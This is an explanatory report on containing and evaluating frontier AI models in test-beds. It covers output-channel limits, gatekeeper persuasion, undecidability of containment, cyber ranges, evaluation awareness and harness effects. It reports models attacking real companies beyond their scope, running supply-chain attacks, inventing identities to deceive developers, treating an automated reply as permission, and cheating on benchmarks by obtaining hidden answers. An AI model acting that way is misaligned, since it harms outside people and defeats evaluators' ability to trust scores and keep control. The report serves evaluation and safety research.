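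OpenAI has since added triggers that refer to particular models. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It applied its strictest security controls to Astra and to all cyber-related work. These triggers are easy to apply because staff do not have to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. However, a model that is weaker overall may still be better at escaping.

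OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that before continuing any reinforcement learning run with its most advanced models, a developer would have to document why the run was safe. This requirement does not depend on measuring capability. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

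Anthropic's 2026 rules for outside testers, introduced after its own incidents, apply when an unreleased model has reduced cyber safeguards, which was the setting of the July failures. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels for model weights that are based instead on the attacker's resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. These levels help a developer decide how well to guard a model against theft, but a developer could meet the highest one and still give an agent too much freedom in a test.

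Biology laboratories match containment to danger by working at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the organism and what the researchers intend to do with it. Anthropic borrowed this idea for the AI Safety Levels in its first scaling policy, in 2023. American biosafety guidance also covers organisms whose danger is uncertain. A laboratory handles a close relative of a level 4 pathogen at level 4 until it has enough data to justify a change.

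| Scheme | Trigger | Main requirements for the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Significant increase in an existing severe risk | Isolated workloads and restricted access, as part of general security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new kind of severe threat | Safeguards throughout development, or a halt until they exist |
| OpenAI, rules of August 2026 | Comparison with a named model, or cyber-related work | Monitoring of runs with tools, and the strictest isolation for Astra and cyber work |
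| Anthropic, outside testers | Unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards | No internet by default, a supervised escape test and live monitoring |
| RAND security levels | The attacker's resources | Protection of the weights from theft |
| Biosafety levels | The organism and the planned work | Suitable rooms, equipment and working practices |

The biological analogy is limited because an AI model, unlike a pathogen, could study its containment and look for flaws. Researchers can also often learn about a pathogen from past infections. A new AI model has no such history, and its danger depends on the tools it has, so AISI's separate axes for tools, host and network suit a test-bed better than a single level for each model.

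A sensible trigger for a test-bed would be evidence that the system might defeat it. The evaluator would then assess whether the system could hack the weakest part of the test-bed's boundary, rather than a military network or a power station. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* found that existing research gave little guidance on how to do this, because studies of hacking ability usually treat the test environment as a background detail.

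### Limiting what the system can say

A system far more capable than people could still escape a secure sandbox by influencing whoever reads its output. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that people should not have two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. At a still higher level, people would have to handle even its logs and test results with great care.

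An evaluator can measure an output channel in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two options, so ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits and can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages. Ordinary text carries far more. If a system writes 500 tokens and can choose each from a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum is:

500 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 7,800 bits

The number of possible messages has about 2,350 digits. Most would be nonsense, so readable text carries much less information than the maximum. But a system that could choose between two equally natural words at each of 500 places could hide 500 bits in a text that looked normal.

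If a system can give only ten yes/no answers, a careful team could plan its response to each of the 1,024 possible messages, but nobody can do this for a page of text. The total number of bits has to cover every session, because ten answers a day add up to 3,650 bits in a year. It also has to include timing, because if an observer can distinguish 16 different delays before each answer, every answer carries another 4 bits unless the evaluator releases all the answers on a fixed schedule.

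An answer can be dangerous to act on even if it is only a few bits long. "Is this system safe to release?" needs only a one-bit answer, and a false one could be disastrous. Limiting the number of bits restricts how complicated a message the system can send, but people still decide how much depends on that message. They may also be unable to judge the answer of a system more capable than they are, which is a separate problem.

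Output limits can work well for tests with automatic grading. Suppose a system attempts 200 tasks inside a sealed environment, and a grader there releases only the number of tasks solved, so the evaluator doesn't read anything the system wrote. There are 201 possible totals, so the result carries less than 8 bits of information.

If a sealed grader releases only a score, nobody can check how the system earned it. CAISI discovered cheating in its tests by reading logs, and a sealed grader would have counted those runs as successes. The grader also reads the system's output, so it becomes part of the containment boundary and a possible target. Releasing only a score is an even bigger problem for a developer who wants to improve the system or use it for open-ended work. This is why Babcock and colleagues considered strict output limits effective but thought they had major drawbacks.

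### The human gatekeeper

Researchers worry about letting a confined AI converse with people because it might persuade someone to release it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an experiment in which he played the AI and another person played its gatekeeper. He persuaded gatekeepers to release him even though they had a financial incentive to refuse, and others later repeated the result.

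These studies, which Babcock and colleagues call informal, are weak evidence about real systems. People played both the AI and the gatekeeper, nobody faced serious consequences, and there were too few games to establish how often a gatekeeper would give in. But the studies do show that instructing a gatekeeper to keep the system confined, even with money at stake, is not a reliable barrier by itself.

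Other routes to release may be more likely than outright persuasion. Someone may release a system without realising it, because a step as harmless-looking as plugging in a cable can be enough. A system could also reach staff who know nothing about the test, or an employee could release it on purpose for ideological reasons. Only a few people need direct contact with the system, so the evaluator can select and train them carefully, but they would then face whatever manipulation the system is capable of.

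Requiring two people to agree before opening the boundary is safer than letting one person decide, especially if one of the two has never spoken to the system and decides from independent records. This protects against one person's bad judgement, but less so if both rely on the same misleading evidence.

### Is perfect containment impossible?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Containment here means a procedure that stops a system from acting when the action would harm people and otherwise lets it act. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that programmers can define harm precisely.

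The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can do this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would provide such a method:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
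2. Take any program T and build a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no method can do this for every T, the perfect checker cannot exist.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the new program is harmful.

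Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would be at least as hard as checking any program. They also apply Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do. If superintelligence is such a property, no general method can recognise it either. The 2016 circularity would then have no perfect solution, because evaluators could not always determine which systems needed the strictest containment.

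#### Particular programs can still be decidable

*On Controllability of AI (2020)* accepts the proof "but only for arbitrary programs". No method works for every program, but people can often settle the question for a particular one. For example, a program that only prints one word obviously stops.

Busy beavers, one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, illustrate this. They are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 candidates with only five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

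Alfonseca and colleagues reply that programmers can verify only highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input, and restricting it that much would make it useless for the hardest problems. The reply is strong if the evaluator has to predict everything the system will do. But the boundary is a separate and much simpler program. An evaluator may be able to prove that a network filter blocks every message the system tries to send, provided the hardware works as described.

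The proof itself depends on this kind of isolation. In step 2, T can run without harming anyone because it is sealed off from the world. The theorem is therefore about predicting which actions would be harmful, and it does not show that a sealed environment must leak. People who want to use the system's output still face the difficulty of prediction, because they have to judge what that output will lead to.

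Real tests also have time limits, so every run stops and the halting problem in its pure form does not arise. This gives the evaluator little practical help, because predicting what a complex agent will do in the next hour may require running it for an hour, and that run needs containment too.

#### A cautious rule can accept false alarms

The proof defines containment as stopping every harmful action and allowing every harmless one. An evaluator can accept a rule that also blocks some harmless actions. A rule that allows only actions proven harmless never permits a harmful one, as long as those proofs and the definition of harm are correct.

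When such a rule makes a mistake, it stops a harmless action. If an agent proposes 1,000 harmless actions and the rule can prove that only 300 of them are harmless, the other 700 are false alarms. A calculator with a fixed list of functions might cause no false alarms. For an agent that writes its own programs and uses open-ended tools, the rule might stop almost everything, and the evaluator would again face the drawbacks of heavy containment.

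## How realistic does a test-bed have to be?

Containment makes a test safer but often reduces its fidelity, which is how closely its environment matches the setting the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Most restrictions that protect outsiders also remove something the system would have in use, such as a search engine, a software package or a live target.

An unrealistic test-bed can make a capability score too low or too high. The score is too low if an agent fails because it can't download a tool it would normally use, and too high if the test-bed lacks a defence that a real target would have. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows security features in its hardest cyber range because they worked badly with nested virtual machines. The virtual machines used to build and isolate the range thus made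 it easier to attack.

Restrictions can also change what a system tends to do, as with the OpenAI models that probed their surroundings when an expected tool was missing. An oddly empty network may reveal to an agent that it is being tested.

A test-bed only has to be realistic in the respects that affect the conclusion drawn from it. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulator had idealised how the gripper gives under pressure and assumed perfectly timed commands, and better graphics would not have revealed either problem.

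### From puzzles to simulated companies

AISI has made its tests of hacking ability steadily more realistic. Many of the early ones were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a vulnerable server to find a secret piece of text. They are easy to grade because a program only has to check the text.

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute was moving away from these puzzles. They usually ran only on Linux, let every machine reach every other, and contained few false leads and little monitoring for the agent to avoid. They also left out the long exploration that a real attack requires, which human players would find boring but which may be where AI systems get stuck.

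The puzzles were also becoming too easy for the models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A cyber range replaces the single server with a simulated company. In the design Ghanem described, dedicated servers run many virtual machines with different operating systems, and firewalls separate parts of the network. AISI could have added firewalls to its existing container software, but would still have struggled to run other operating systems or realistic monitoring. The clues in a range also have to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe another part of the network. Software that assembles ranges automatically rarely produces such connections. Good ranges are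 scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

Invented people and data let an evaluator measure harm without causing it. The evaluator can fill a database with made-up customer records and check whether any leave the simulated network. A program can play an employee who opens email and installs software, and a local copy of a code-sharing site can stand in for the real one.

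Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, so test designers need to choose invented names carefully. Internet standards reserve address endings such as ".test" and ".example" for tests and documentation, so nobody can register a real site under them.

An evaluator can also add realism by using real software with no planted flaws, as Irregular does in its FrontierCyber benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Those flaws also exist outside the test, so closing the network doesn't fully contain the danger. The evaluator also has to protect the logs and tell the products' developers what the model found.

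### What the ranges measured

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

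AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally able versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so these figures alone are weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

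The earlier version failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its score was little evidence of whether it could attack that equipment.

Both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that a real security team would have removed in the first hour could still complete all 32 steps. Agents also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access.

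AISI then built harder ranges. Its newest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

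| Test | What the agent faces | Reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | Separate puzzles | Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent (April 2026) | A company network and a long chain of steps |
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company | Newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | Defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts |
| Zero Energy | A well-protected company with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs (December 2026) | A security team, cloud services, real users and some Windows protections |

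A realistic network has more settings to get wrong. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could skip part of the attack. The mistake had no effect outside the range and changed only how the score should be interpreted. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

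Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The same test can therefore be easier than attacking a real bank but harder than attacking a real small business.

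### Recognising a test

A realistic environment should also be harder to recognise as a test. Evaluation awareness, where a system recognises that it is or may be in a test, is a particular problem for propensity evaluations, which are meant to measure how the system acts when the consequences are real.

Anthropic used four methods to study awareness in the transcripts of its 2026 incidents:

- reading the model's written reasoning, although models do not always write down everything that influences them;
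- pausing a run to ask the model about its situation, although its answer depends on the wording of the question;
- using software that interprets the model's internal activity, although such software can produce false explanations;
- editing the evidence in a transcript and rerunning the model from that point to see whether its actions change.

The last method is especially useful because it tests whether the model's belief affects its behaviour. But the model still sees its earlier actions in the transcript, so it may carry on partly because it has already started.

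During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 described what it saw as part of a simulation in 72 per cent of cases. It didn't address whether what it saw was simulated in 27 per cent, and clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1 per cent. These figures come from one run in which the prompt described a simulation, so they aren't a general rate of evaluation awareness, which will vary with the model, the task and the prompt.

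A model's statements about its environment may also have little effect on its actions. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its most harmful plan. With added signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which the model's output mentioned this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns, roughly the same share as without the added signs.

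A much clearer message did change its behaviour. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. An evaluator therefore shouldn't discard a run just because the model mentions a test, or assume the mention had no effect.

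Newer models pose a different difficulty. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network.

Suppose a model decides that it is in a simulation in 60 per cent of test runs and acts harmfully in half of those:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

If the model mistook a real network for a simulated one in only 10 per cent of runs, the rate of harmful action would fall to 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.50). If it made that mistake as often as it correctly recognised the simulation in the test, the rate would stay at 30 per cent. The simulation cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because the model never encounters a real network in it.

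### Mistaking reality for a test

Evaluators have worried for years that an AI system would notice it was being tested and behave better than usual. In the Irregular incidents, the systems instead mistook real targets for part of an exercise.

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model explained such evidence away, treating the security companies' scanners that installed its harmful package as scripted actors in the exercise.

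Mythos 5's judgement seems to have worsened after it chose a plan. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. The share had fallen to about 15 per cent by the model's 250th action and was near zero by the time it published the package. When the model admitted some risk, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

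More convincing simulations could in principle make an agent more likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that a hacking task is simulated, and then sees a sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:10, so the agent should put the chance that the internet is real at about 9 per cent. If better simulations made the sign only twice as likely on the real internet, that chance would be about 2 per cent.

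But signs add up, and three independent signs of the stronger kind would bring the chance to about 91 per cent. Mythos 5 had many signs that its situation was real and still became less willing to acknowledge it, so good simulations cannot fully explain this. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and did not find a single one.

The other models made different mistakes. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead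 much less often.

An agent has to recognise both what is real and what it has permission to touch. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations during tests run by Irregular. Google said that Gemini had believed the targets were in scope and had stopped in all three cases, but it stopped only after gaining access. Raftari argues that evaluators can measure whether an agent recognises a forbidden target before or after it gets in.

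Anthropic has added a hacking exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality and has no permitted solution, a combination it had never tested models on before. A test like this is more useful if the prompt states which machines the agent may touch, since that rule applies whether the other machines are real or simulated.

### What a full simulation can show

In September 2026, AISI published a test of how a model behaves when it can attack people outside its assigned task. AISI simulated the whole environment, including the internet targets and the software developers the model contacted. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

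According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These were supply-chain attacks, which put harmful code into software that other people use. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

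Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test with no human supervisor may misrepresent a model that would have waited for a real answer, but it also shows that the model can consider itself authorised on weak grounds.

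No evaluator could responsibly run this test on real developers. In a simulation, the evaluator can repeat it many times and change one condition at a time. AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the task to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions don't fully explain the attacks.

The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single rate, because all three faced the same kind of environment. Astra's rate was about 4.6 times Sol's. But if Astra was better at recognising that it was in a simulation, and less careful when it did, evaluation awareness could explain part of the gap. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of the test, and concludes only that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

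OpenAI's own simulation, based on its internal coding tasks, gave more favourable results for the same model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as the better-aligned model. A model may be more careful than its predecessor in ordinary programming and more reckless when someone asks it to hack a target with its filters off, so both results could be right, and neither simulation can replace the other.

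A simulation based on past incidents can also miss new kinds of failure. AISI found such incidents valuable for designing its test, but acknowledged that a full assessment also requires spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### Live internet or simulation only?

Supporters of live internet access want agents to have the tools and information a human attacker would have. A stored copy of the internet will always lack something, and a model may notice the gaps. Some attacks also depend on services that an evaluator cannot easily reproduce, such as the cloud systems many companies use to manage employees' logins.

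Recent evidence weakens this case. AISI did all of its Zero Energy runs with the internet off, and the two Astra models still showed a large jump in ability. The models might have been faster with live access, but the evaluators did not need it to find that they could break into a well-protected network. An evaluator can also supply many tools in advance.

Live access does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness either. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and mostly called it a simulation. If a model mistakes the real world for a test, a more realistic test-bed does not guarantee that the evaluator will see how the model behaves when it believes the consequences are real.

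Supervision makes live internet access safer, but the supervisor has to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Outside systems installed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, so a review that evening would have been too late. In AISI's July tests, which used live internet access, the evaluators named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explicitly say how the agents could and could not use the internet. Clearer instructions would have helped, but they cannot replace a network filter.

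Simulation should therefore be the default, especially for propensity evaluations that invite a system to misbehave. Live access is easier to justify when the evaluation needs a service that the evaluator cannot copy, and a filter can limit the agent to that service. To test how well an agent attacks a real company, the evaluator can ask a company for permission. Security firms already carry out authorised attacks on their clients' networks, and AISI plans to track how AI-assisted versions of these attacks perform on real systems. The client's defenders can then take part, providing the active opposition that AISI's ranges have lacked.

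## What does a test-bed score show about a system?

A score records how often a system succeeded at a set of tasks under particular conditions. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated company in all 12 runs of AISI's Zero Energy test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that this result showed the model's minimum capability, not its upper limit.

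### What a success proves

Passing the same test can be evidence of different abilities, depending on the conditions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical task in which a model receives code with a security flaw and has to use the flaw to obtain hidden information. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may repeat a solution from memory. If the model can search the internet, it may find a published description of the flaw, so a pass shows that it can use known flaws but not that it can discover new ones. Turning off internet access prevents the model from looking up the flaw, but a real attacker would normally be online. The evaluator therefore has to decide which ability to measure before choosing the conditions.

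AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators can also inflate a score by using the same tasks to draw out a system's full ability and to run the final test. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 42 per cent on average. On 50 new tasks of the same difficulty, that prompt's expected score is still 30 per cent. AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason.

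Success at one kind of work is weak evidence of success at another, so a high programming score does not show that a model can choose a good research question. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

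### Why a failure proves less

An evaluator has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that a system failed a task because it lacks the ability. One is poor elicitation. AISI uses better prompts, tools and training to improve elicitation, and it looks for ways around safeguards that might make a model refuse a task it could do. In its early account, written before February 2025, the institute said it was still far from getting as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

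Elicitation takes time, so AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days. Concerning or surprising results led to one or two weeks of further work, including manual testing, and several weeks of intensive expert testing could follow. The weakness of this approach is that if a quick test misses something, nobody runs the longer ones. AISI said it was an open question how well the quick tests could replace the slow ones.

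A short time limit can also turn a success into a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of Zero Energy, but the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median took about 15 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes.

Broken tasks lower a system's score however well the system is elicited. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. If that figure covers all 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had solved by August are impossible, Astra solved about 54 per cent of the solvable tasks.

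### Repeated attempts

A system that usually fails may still succeed if it can keep trying. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 40 per cent over 10 attempts and 92 per cent over 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An evaluator who tries the attack once will therefore probably see it fail, even though an attacker who tries it 50 times will probably succeed.

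The formula applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, and an average over many tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. It might have a 5 per cent chance on every task, and would then solve about 92 of them at least once in 50 attempts. Or it might always solve the same five tasks and never the others, so 50 attempts would still produce only five solutions. The evaluator has to repeat each task to find out which case is closer to the truth.

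The number of attempts also limits what an evaluator can conclude from repeated failure. A system with a 26 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row in about one in 20 tests, so ten failures don't rule out a substantial ability. Fifty failures in a row would be about as unlikely for a system with a 6 per cent chance. Neither calculation applies if the task is broken or every attempt uses the same bad prompt, because the attempts then share a cause of failure.

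How much an attacker gains from extra attempts depends on what each attempt costs and whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone who asks a model for 50 designs for a new drug may not be able to tell which one is good. The median run of Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 runs would cost about $8,400, which many criminal groups could afford. But on a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

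To interpret a score, readers need to know how many attempts the model had at each task. Willison quotes a result of 99.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within four attempts. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate on a single attempt could have been as low as 70 per cent, since 1 − 0.30⁴ is about 99.2 per cent.

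### The harness is part of what is measured

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each harness at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

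| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the maximum. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter but a lot with the Standard harness, where Astra oddly scored lower at low effort than at no effort.

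ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the safer guide for decisions about containment, because anyone with access to those features can use them.

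Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement over Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's scores, had already shown how much preserved reasoning and shortened conversations could help Sol.

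A harness can change what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure was more than a hundred times lower with its product harness and instructions than with the simpler, generic instructions it uses to test research models. OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its programming agent, in another.

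Even a hundredfold reduction in the attack rate may leave a serious risk. If a model attacked outside systems in 50 per cent of runs with the simple instructions and 0.5 per cent with the product harness, 10,000 runs of the product would still produce about 50 attacks. The 0.5 per cent rate would be the right one for judging the product, but the test-bed would have to withstand attacks in half of all runs.

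Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators of a product access it as its users would, with the same tools, memory and filters. A customer-service agent's instructions and filters may prevent it from inventing a refund policy, for example, so a test of the model alone could overstate the danger. That test could also understate the danger if the agent can issue refunds and the model can't.

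### When a system cheats

Cheating makes it unclear which runs count as successes. METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

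METR was trying to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives a model many tasks that people have also completed, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

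| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting round the task is as good as doing it |

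METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is a sensible default because the model gains nothing from cheating. This method can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first, and it can overestimate a model if METR fails to notice the cheating and counts it as success.

Discarding the runs avoids guessing what would have happened, but it works only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. Models may well cheat more when they are stuck, and then discarding those runs removes many likely failures. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

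Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know whether the system can reach the goal by any means. A score counted this way may be relevant to containment, since a model that can defeat a grader might also defeat other parts of the test-bed, but it is a poor measure of programming ability.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This is reasonable, but the conclusion did not rest mainly on METR's own measurement.

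Ratios between horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, a 71-hour horizon does not mean that a system is six times as capable as one with an 11.3-hour horizon.

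The way an evaluator scores cheating can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A solves 60 legitimately, fails 35 and cheats on 5, while model B solves 50 legitimately, fails 20 and cheats on 30. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, A leads by 60 per cent to 50. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, B leads by 71 per cent to 63, and if those runs count as successes, B leads by 80 per cent to 65.

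Models differ enough in how often they cheat for this to matter. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the estimated chance of cheating ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. These rates also depend on the test. A researcher on the project said that instructions such as "Do your own work" could sometimes reduce cheating, and METR believes that wording affects it too.

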